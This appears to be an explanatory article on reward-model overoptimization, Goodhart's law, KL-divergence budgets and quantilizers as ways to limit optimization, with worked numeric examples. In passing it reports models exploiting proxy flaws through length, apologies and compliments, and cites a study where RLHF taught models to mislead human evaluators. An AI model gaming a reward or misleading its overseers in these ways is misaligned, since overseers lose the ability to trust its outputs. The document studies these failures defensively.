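# Using better reward specification to lower risk instead of optimizing harder

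## The choice that a better reward function opens

Developers improve most AI systems by optimizing them against a score, either by training the system to score higher or by searching its outputs for ones that score well. The score is always an imperfect proxy for something developers care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether an answer is correct and useful. When developers find a more accurate score, they can optimize harder and get a more capable system. They can also keep the amount of optimization the same, accept a smaller gain in capability, and reduce the risk that the system earns a high score by doing something nobody wanted.

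Suppose a team maintains a chatbot. Annotators compared 30,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons. This is a second neural network that scores each answer and predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The team then trained the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In trial runs, the answers improved for a while and then got worse, although the scores kept rising, so the team stopped the real run somewhat before the point where the answers had begun to get worse. A year later, the team has 300,000 comparisons and retrains the reward model on all of them. It now has to decide how long to train the chatbot against the new reward model.

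The extra data is worth having. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that more comparisons gave better results and less deterioration under heavy optimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared ways of running several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found that pooling the preference data from every round protected best against that deterioration.

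An answer's true reward is how good it really is by the standard the team cares about. Its proxy reward is its score from the reward model. Nobody can measure the true reward directly, so experimenters often use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measure against that. The reference policy is the chatbot before this training ("policy" is the field's word for the rule by which a system chooses its outputs). Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours high proxy reward. A developer can apply it without training by using best-of-n, which means drawing n answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward.

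Researchers usually track how far optimization has gone with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For each output sampled from the optimized model, they divide its probability under that model by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these values, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference policy opened one reply in a hundred with a compliment to the user, and the trained chatbot opens every reply with one but has otherwise not changed. The divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference policy had opened half its replies with a compliment, the divergence would be only about 0.7 nats. Making a rare behaviour common therefore produces much more divergence than strengthening one that was already common.

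KL divergence is still a rough gauge. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. They advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

### Why the score fails under pressure

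Overoptimization is optimizing past the point where further gains in proxy reward come with lower true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. It gives a good answer (true acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model's scores depend partly on acceptability and partly on an irrelevant feature that the bad answer has in abundance. It scores the good answer 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64. On ordinary output this looks like a decent reward model, because it scores the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad one rarely appears.

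With these numbers, a single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises that to 0.84, because the reward model mostly has good and mediocre answers to choose between. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because the bad answer appears in 87% of batches and the reward model picks it whenever it appears. Meanwhile, the average proxy reward rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

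Researchers attribute such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy also selects for its noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, the outputs with the highest proxy reward rank there partly because they are good and partly because their error happens to be favorable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the players will be less good than the team expected from their height. The shortfall is the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward obtained. Gao and colleagues calculate it exactly for the case where true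 reward and error are both normally distributed. An output whose proxy reward is x above average has an expected true reward of x · V / (V + N) above average, where V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. Expected true reward therefore keeps rising with proxy reward, but more slowly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system to extreme outputs, unlike any on which the relation between proxy and true reward was learned, and that relation no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and a chatbot optimized hard enough writes very long answers where people wanted short ones. They had seen this in practice, and they attribute most of the eventual decline in true reward in their experiments to extremal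 failure. It is also the harder of the two to foresee. *Embedded Agency* warns that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization.

The remaining mechanisms are causal Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial manipulation and cautioned against extrapolating their results to systems capable of it.

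### Three places to put the limit

Suppose the chatbot team had found that true reward peaked at about 10 nats with the old reward model, and had stopped at 8. With the new reward model, it can keep the limit at 8 nats, raise it until the shortfall returns to its previous size, or raise it to the point where true reward now peaks. The first option is a fixed limit, and the other two are tracking limits because the limit moves as the reward model improves.

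The regressional formula shows the difference between keeping the optimization limit fixed and optimizing harder until the shortfall returns to its old size. Suppose true reward and noise each have a variance of 1 under the old reward model, and the new model halves the noise. The table shows the results for an answer exactly at the selection cut-off.

| | Answers that reach the cut-off | True reward above average | Shortfall |
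|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 1 in 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New reward model, fixed limit | 1 in 13 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| New reward model, old shortfall restored | 1 in 140 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping the limit fixed removes about two fifths of the shortfall and still improves the true reward by 15%. Using the whole gain to optimize harder doubles the true reward but leaves the shortfall as large as before. By these figures, keeping the limit fixed gives up most of the possible improvement. But the calculation includes only noise, so it makes harder optimization look better than it is. Selecting one answer in 140 leads to less familiar answers than selecting one in 13, and the formula leaves out anything that could go wrong with them.

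Once extremal failure enters, true reward peaks at some divergence, and better data moves that peak outwards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude that the KL budget, a ceiling on the divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Slower growth would miss attainable reward, and faster growth would risk overoptimization. Ten times the data would then raise the budget by about 2.3 nats (ln 10), moving the chatbot team's peak from 10 to roughly 12.3. They tested the underlying law with a gold reward model as the judge, and leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

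True reward is highest at the peak, but if the curve is smooth, the last stretch of optimization before the peak adds almost no true reward, while the proxy keeps climbing and the shortfall grows. The team also has to find the peak using human evaluators, and optimization affects what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers on a question-answering task before RLHF and 65.1% after it. On a programming task, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Suppose stronger optimization cut a chatbot's wrong answers from 10% to 8% of its output, but reviewers' acceptance of them rose as it did in the question-answering experiment. Wrong answers that got past review would increase from 4.1% of output to 5.2%.

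In the same experiments, when models were wrong, those optimized against the correct reward misled people far less often than those optimized against the flawed one. So a better reward model probably reduces the problem at a given level of optimization pressure, but it is still unclear whether optimizing harder would bring it back.

There are reasons to think it often will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, makes the working assumption that supervision gets harder as a system's capabilities exceed the overseer's by more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI research agents on human feedback optimizes their work to appear correct, which over time could make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026)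 describes human judgement as already "fast becoming the weak link" as outputs become longer and more complex. These are mostly arguments, not measurements, but they all concern the same weakness in the case for the peak, which is that a more capable chatbot comes with less reliable checks on it.

### What the safety margin measures

The safety margin is how far the chosen amount of optimization is below the amount at which harm is expected. If the chatbot team counts a decline in average true reward as the harm, its margin was 2 nats before the reward function improved. The margin grows to 4.3 nats if the team keeps its limit fixed, and falls to zero if it optimizes all the way to the peak of average true reward.

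That arithmetic needs a known breaking point, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) denies that anyone can locate it in advance. This is too strong for average reward in a controlled setting. Gao and colleagues settled on a formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The denial is much more plausible for rare and severe failures, because developers cannot run the system past the breaking point a few times to find out where it lies. Distance in nats also doesn't measure danger. In its table of mitigations, *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, describes distance from a safe initial policy as unrelated to risk and hard to tune. A wide margin in nats is therefore evidence of caution but a poor guide to how much risk remains.

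An average shortfall can also mislead. A shortfall of 0.01 per answer may mean that every answer is 0.01 worse than it looked, or that one answer in 10,000 is worse by 100 and the rest are as good as they looked. A tenfold increase in ordinary preference data could remove the everyday error but leave the rare disaster, which hardly appears in the data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showing that whether overoptimization is merely useless or actively harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the proxy's error.

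Good accuracy on a test set is not enough either. If the proxy were within some small ε of the true reward for every policy the system could adopt, maximizing the proxy would yield a policy whose true reward is at most 2ε below that of the best available policy. But a test set covers only the outputs that somebody thought to test, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that an error which looks small on those outputs may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches.

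Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless. In their mathematical model, catastrophe comes from pursuing a slightly wrong objective with great competence, while random or simple behaviour is safe. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. This is the best theoretical support for some kind of limit, but developers still have to find the right amount.

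### Satisficing and mild optimization

The idea of deliberately stopping short of the maximum is older than reward models. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described agents that satisfice, meaning they look for a good enough option and stop when they find one. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that designers build AI systems to do the same with expected reward.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, found a flaw in this suggestion. If a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. The satisficer would accept that plan because it meets the threshold, which sets a minimum result but doesn't limit how the system achieves it.

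In a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, researchers gave the name mild optimization to the broader problem of how to design systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard". They included this alongside work on specifying goals better because they expected specifications to stay imperfect and thought systems should tolerate the errors. One partial answer they discussed is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the best. They counted early stopping, which ends training before the score is as high as it could go, as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. They also cited computer games, where developers restrict how far ahead a chess program may search because "challenge the player, but not too much" is hard to write down as an objective. They observed that many AI systems of the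 time were mild optimizers only because the systems lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder, and they expected this to become less and less dependable as systems improved.

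## Working out what the improvement buys

To choose between the three limits, a developer needs to know how true reward changes as optimization gets stronger, and how a better reward model changes that curve. Most later work starts from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model.

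### How true reward rises and falls

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the true reward, counted from the reference policy's average. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning that

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between reward models. In both formulas, α drives the rise and β the decline. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where all logarithms here and throughout are natural. The hardest selection in the experiments, best-of-60,000, has a divergence of about 10 nats.

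Under the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β can move the peak much further out. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the reference policy, where its slope approaches infinity.

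These are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much more erratic. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the example also shows the method's main weakness. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and its gold model, but not any additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

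Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so true reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across all sizes and attribute the whole improvement to β. The size of the language model mattered much less. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization. But its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and its shortfall was almost the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes. If the result holds more widely, a developer who upgrades the chatbot but keeps the old reward model has no reason to raise the limit.

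More preference data also helped, but the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not change true reward, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when GPT-4's judgments were used as the true reward, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

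### The three limits compared

This example uses invented numbers and the best-of-n formula. Suppose α is 1 and a better reward model lowers β from 1/4 to 1/6. The example assumes the proxy predicts a reward of αd, which is what the true reward would be if nothing went wrong at the extremes. The true reward falls short of that by βd².

| | Divergence (nats) | n | True reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
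| Old reward model, at its peak | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New reward model, fixed limit | 4 | 147 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| New reward model, old shortfall restored | 6 | 1,100 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| New reward model, at its peak | 9 | 22,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With the fixed limit, the developer gets two thirds of the available improvement and a smaller shortfall. Moving from there to the new peak adds 0.17 to the true reward and 0.83 to the shortfall. The last stretch, from 6 nats to 9, has the worst tradeoff, since it adds 0.05 to the true reward and 0.50 to the shortfall and takes twenty times as many samples. A developer might still want that last 0.05 if a competitor were about to get the same gain.

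The calculation with noise alone, in the previous section, pointed the other way because true reward never peaked there.

The larger the improvement, the more true reward a developer gives up by keeping the limit fixed. Suppose the old limit was at the old peak, and the new reward model multiplies β by a fraction r and leaves α unchanged. The best-of-n formula then implies that the fixed limit captures a fraction r of the extra true reward available and multiplies the shortfall by r, while moving to the new peak multiplies the shortfall by 1/r. In the table, r is 2/3. If an improvement cut β by only a tenth, the fixed limit would capture 90% of the gain. If β halved, it would capture half, and moving to the new peak would double the shortfall. Keeping the limit fixed therefore gives up little true reward after one small improvement, but the loss grows if a developer keeps the same limit through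 many of them.

The table probably understates the shortfall, because real proxy rewards tend to exceed αd. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew only roughly in proportion to d, so a developer should measure it instead of calculating it from α.

Fresh comparisons can also raise true reward without raising the limit. Suppose a developer divides a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up to d, the formula implies that true reward is βd log k higher than in a single-stage run with the same d. Gao and colleagues note that this can hold only up to some number of stages, and that it does not address the regressional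 part of the problem.

### How much optimization the data can support

α and β depend on data so irregularly that a developer who has collected ten times as many comparisons can't look up their new values. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that includes the data directly. Under this law, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

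They derive this from a simplified model of the problem. It has a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any information about reward, and the optimized policy has only the results of the M comparisons. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

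σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how far a policy can shift probability towards better answers. The reference policy ignores reward, so the reward of its answer is a random draw from the normal distribution. For a policy within K nats of the reference, a standard inequality from information theory caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The lowest of these caps is σ√(2K).

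The data term comes from counting the answers that the comparisons cover. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of 2pM normal draws is, on average, at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when both the budget and the data are large. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks all of them. The policy then draws a random subset of up to e^K suitable answers from the ranked ones and picks the best.

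To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n. With the smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern also held for a second optimization method, which reweights the answers by their proxy reward, and when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

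The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, and M was increased by adding prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

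The fits concern the height of the peak. The advice to raise the budget with the logarithm of the data comes from the theory, where the exact term is log(pM) and M is the amount of data. Because p is a stylized stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, nobody can measure it for a real chatbot, so a developer can't calculate the right budget from the formula. But log(pM) is log p + log M, so ten times the data adds 2.3 nats to the budget whatever p is.

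Under the formula, a fixed limit can also cancel some or all of the benefit of extra data. The chatbot team from the previous section stopped at 8 nats and went from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000. If every answer suited every prompt, the data term would rise from 11.0 to 13.3. Both values are above 8, so the limit would keep the ceiling at 4σ, and the extra comparisons would add nothing to the attainable reward. If only one answer in a hundred suited a given prompt, the data term would rise from 6.4 to 8.7, but the limit would stop the ceiling at 4σ, up from about 3.6σ.

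In the worked example, by contrast, true reward rose by a third at the fixed limit. Both results can be right, because the bound applies to the best possible policy and real policies fall short of it. A real reward model misranks some answers, and better data lets the developer use the same 8 nats to move the policy toward answers that are actually better. The less the old reward model misranked, the less true reward can rise at a fixed limit. A team can find out how much it would gain only by optimizing against each reward model up to the old limit and measuring true reward.

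The safety benefit can't be calculated from the theory either. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy reward of an answer is its expected true reward given the data. Proxy and true reward are therefore equal on average for every policy, so there is no shortfall to reduce. In that model, optimizing beyond what the data supports gains nothing but does no harm. The warning that growing the budget too fast leads to overoptimization is based on declines that researchers have seen in experiments with imperfect proxies.

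### Checking that the reward model has improved

So far we have assumed that the new reward model is better. The usual evidence for this is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Those pairs normally consist of answers written before the new round of optimization, so a model with high accuracy can still have a serious flaw. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the reward model would rank 92% of random pairs of different answers correctly because the bad answer was so rare, yet best-of-100 usually returned that answer.

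*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real flaw of this kind, in a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If few of the held-out answers contained apologies, the error would barely affect accuracy, but a chatbot trained against that reward model would still be rewarded for apologizing.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could also differ considerably in how badly they overoptimized.

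The most encouraging result comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the same models chose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. But choosing the best of 16 applies only about 1.8 nats of optimization, so the result is little evidence of how reliable the reward models would be at 8 nats.

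The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning against 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 produced about equally good trained models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the one being trained, and even top-scoring reward models then often brought no improvement. The researchers conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which makes sense for comparing peaks but hides any later decline, and the decline matters as much as the peak to a developer deciding how far to optimize.

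Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time to reach a given gain grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long. In the paper's experiments, training on a proxy with widely spread scores could give better results than training on the true reward. A new reward model may therefore move the chatbot faster or slower than the old one, so a fixed limit on training steps can allow a different amount of optimization.

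Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning and finds that some errors slow progress or lead to reward hacking, some make no difference, and some help. For example, a low score for a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one. The paper also introduces versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm to training. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

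One of their proofs, which bears directly on the choice of limit, shows that wrong scores for answers the initial policy almost never gives have a negligible effect on training. The guarantee holds for a run of a given length only if the initial probability of those answers is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. If the developer uses the better reward model to train for longer, the guarantee may therefore no longer cover an error that was provably harmless under the old limit, though the error could still turn out to be harmless.

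All this favours testing reward models by optimizing against them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a full training run as the gold-standard test, but one too expensive for routine use, and tries to predict its outcome from cheaper tasks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle individual users' preferences, checks its scores against the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

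The chatbot team can afford a version of this test that uses best-of-n. For each of a few hundred prompts, the team draws a large pool of answers from the reference policy and scores them with both the old and the new reward model. From one pool, the team can work out which answers each reward model would select at every n up to the pool's size. A pool of 8,192 answers reaches about 8 nats. People then judge a sample of the selected answers without being told which reward model chose them. If the budget limits the number of judgements for a test set, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* suggests using them on more answers per prompt before adding prompts.

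If the team keeps the old limit, the gain in true reward is the difference between the two curves at that limit. Fitting α and β to each curve gives estimates for the other two options. To compare shortfalls as well, the team has to put both reward models' scores on a common scale, because doubling every score doubles the predicted gain without changing ranking accuracy. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers may overlook such calibration problems if they rely only on benchmark results.

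The pool should be large enough to test well past the limit the team intends to use, because a curve that is still rising when the data ends gives little idea of how close the decline is. The figures in nats don't carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, which uses much more divergence for the same improvement, so a team that trains its chatbot this way still needs some trial runs. The team should also be cautious about the far end of either curve, since people are worse at spotting wrong answers from a model that RLHF has optimized for their approval.

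## Limiting choice to the top fraction of a trusted distribution

A chatbot team can run trials past the point where more optimization starts to lower true reward, but such trials are too dangerous for a developer whose system could crash a stock market. A quantilizer limits optimization without anyone having to find that point. It caps how much more likely any harmful action can become, relative to the source it draws actions from, even if nobody can say which actions are harmful. But that source must be acceptably safe to begin with.

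Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in 2015. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The base distribution, which is the source of actions, might be everything a human trader could do, weighted by how likely the trader is to do it.

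### The rule and its guarantee

A q-quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by proxy reward.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the actions' probabilities under the base distribution, until the total reaches q.
3. It draws one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 0.1, every action above the cut-off becomes ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and every action below it gets zero probability. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

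Taylor's guarantee follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its cost, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The inequality requires that costs never be negative, because giving more weight to an action with negative cost could lower the total. If a human trader would crash the market in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would crash it in at most one out of 10,000.

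In the earlier example with three possible answers, the bad answer had a base probability of 2% and the highest proxy reward. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer gives the bad answer 4% of the time and the good one 96% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for best-of-4. With q = 0.01, however, the quantilizer always gives the bad answer, because that answer alone fills the top 1%. The guarantee still holds but rules nothing out, since its limit on the bad answer's probability is 2% divided by 0.01, which is more than 100%.

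Suppose the developer knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k. Of all the rules that guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward. If a rule makes one action t times as likely as the base distribution does, and that action accounts for the entire cost, the rule's expected cost could be tk. So a rule with this guarantee can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. The highest proxy reward within that limit comes from giving actions 1/q times their base probability, in order of score, until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

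This is also why the system has to choose at random. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to the idea, asked why the system shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile. People might choose that option only once in a billion times, and a system that always took it would make it a billion times as likely.

For actions above the cut-off, the ratio of new to old probability is 1/q, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. Limiting KL divergence to that value does not guarantee the same limit on the ratio. Suppose a system takes an action 1% of the time that has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the base distribution, and otherwise follows that distribution. Its divergence is only about 0.22 nats, but the action is ten billion times as likely as before.

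### What a better objective buys

The cost in Taylor's bound can be the size of the proxy's error. Suppose true and proxy rewards both run from 0 to 1, and the proxy is off by 0.001 on average over the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the expected error of the chosen action is at most 0.1. If a better objective halves the average error, keeping q at 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.05. The developer could instead lower q to 0.005, which leaves the bound at 0.1 and makes selection twice as strict, adding one bit (0.69 nats) of optimization.

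Subtracting the largest possible expected error from the average proxy reward of the selected actions shows what that bit is worth, because the result is a level of true reward that the quantilizer is sure to reach on average. The table assumes that the base distribution spreads proxy rewards evenly between 0 and 1.

| | q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected error | Guaranteed true reward |
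|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old objective | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| New objective, same q | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.050 | 0.945 |
| New objective, old error bound restored | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| New objective, q with the highest guarantee | 0.032 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.968 |

With the new objective, keeping q the same raises the guarantee by 0.05, while halving q adds almost nothing. The guarantee is highest when q is larger than the developer's original value, which means optimizing less than before. That original value was already too small for the old objective, for which the best q was about 0.045.

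These worst-case figures assume that the proxy's errors are all overestimates of the actions at the very top of the ranking. If the errors were unrelated to the ranking, the expected error would stay at 0.0005 for any q, and stricter selection would be worthwhile. A long upper tail of proxy rewards would also make the extra bit more valuable. Real proxies fall between the worst case and unrelated errors, but regressional Goodhart is a reason to expect overestimates near the top.

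### Letting q follow the proxy

A developer who wants a tracking limit needs a rule for how fast q should fall as the objective improves. One proposal is to derive q from a generalization bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error over actions from the base distribution. The developer gets this bound by testing the proxy on actions not used in its training and adding a statistical margin to the measured error. The developer then picks the distribution over actions that does best in the worst case across all possible true reward functions consistent with the bound.

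If the bound is on the average absolute error, the best rule is always a quantilizer, and the calculation gives its q. The proposal also covers proxies that give a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. In that case, the best rule sometimes also excludes the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to trust.

Under such a rule, better evidence about the proxy lets the system optimize harder. The appeal is that the system should become more capable while the amount of Goodharting, meaning the loss from selecting for the proxy's errors, stays about constant. The bound on this loss stays exactly constant if q falls in proportion to the average error. Choosing q to maximize the guarantee can be more cautious. With evenly spread proxy rewards, halving the average error reduces both the best q and the bound by a factor of about 1.4, so the improvement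 is split between capability and safety.

The evidence is harder to get for rare and severe failures. If a developer checks 10,000 actions from the base distribution and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer might then fail up to 3% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.03% would take a million checks without a failure.

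Whichever rule developers adopt, they will always be tempted to optimize a little harder. Each small adjustment to q brings a visible gain and usually little visible damage, so developers may not notice that they have crossed a threshold until something has gone badly wrong. A calculated q is perhaps less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand, because a developer who wants to optimize harder has to produce evidence that the proxy has improved. But the calculation also has settings that developers can adjust, such as the confidence level and the choice of test cases.

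Leaving q alone is easier for an outsider to check, since they only have to compare two numbers. It also leaves room for mistakes. If the new objective's average error turned out to be 0.001 after all, a developer who had kept q at 0.01 would be back at the old bound of 0.1, while one who had lowered it to 0.005 would have a bound of 0.2.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Taylor's bound multiplies the risk in the base distribution, so it's only as good as that distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions come from and leaves the question open. The usual answer is to base them on human behavior. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests having many people solve the task and training a model to generate what they might do. In the comments, one reader proposes using a language model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, since it learned to predict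 human text. Another points out that such models also learned from a lot of fiction, which skews their predictions of what people do on some topics.

Even a good imitator makes small errors, and these matter because the quantilizer multiplies them. Suppose people would take some disastrous action one time in a million, but the model imitating them would take it one time in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the developer would believe the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, when it could be 1 in 100. The imitator would look almost perfect in testing, because the two rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

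*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines the related method of penalizing a system for moving away from an imitation of a trusted policy. It gives a reason to expect strange policies with high proxy reward and low true reward even at moderate KL divergence. It proposes using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would make the base policy more trustworthy but the system less autonomous.

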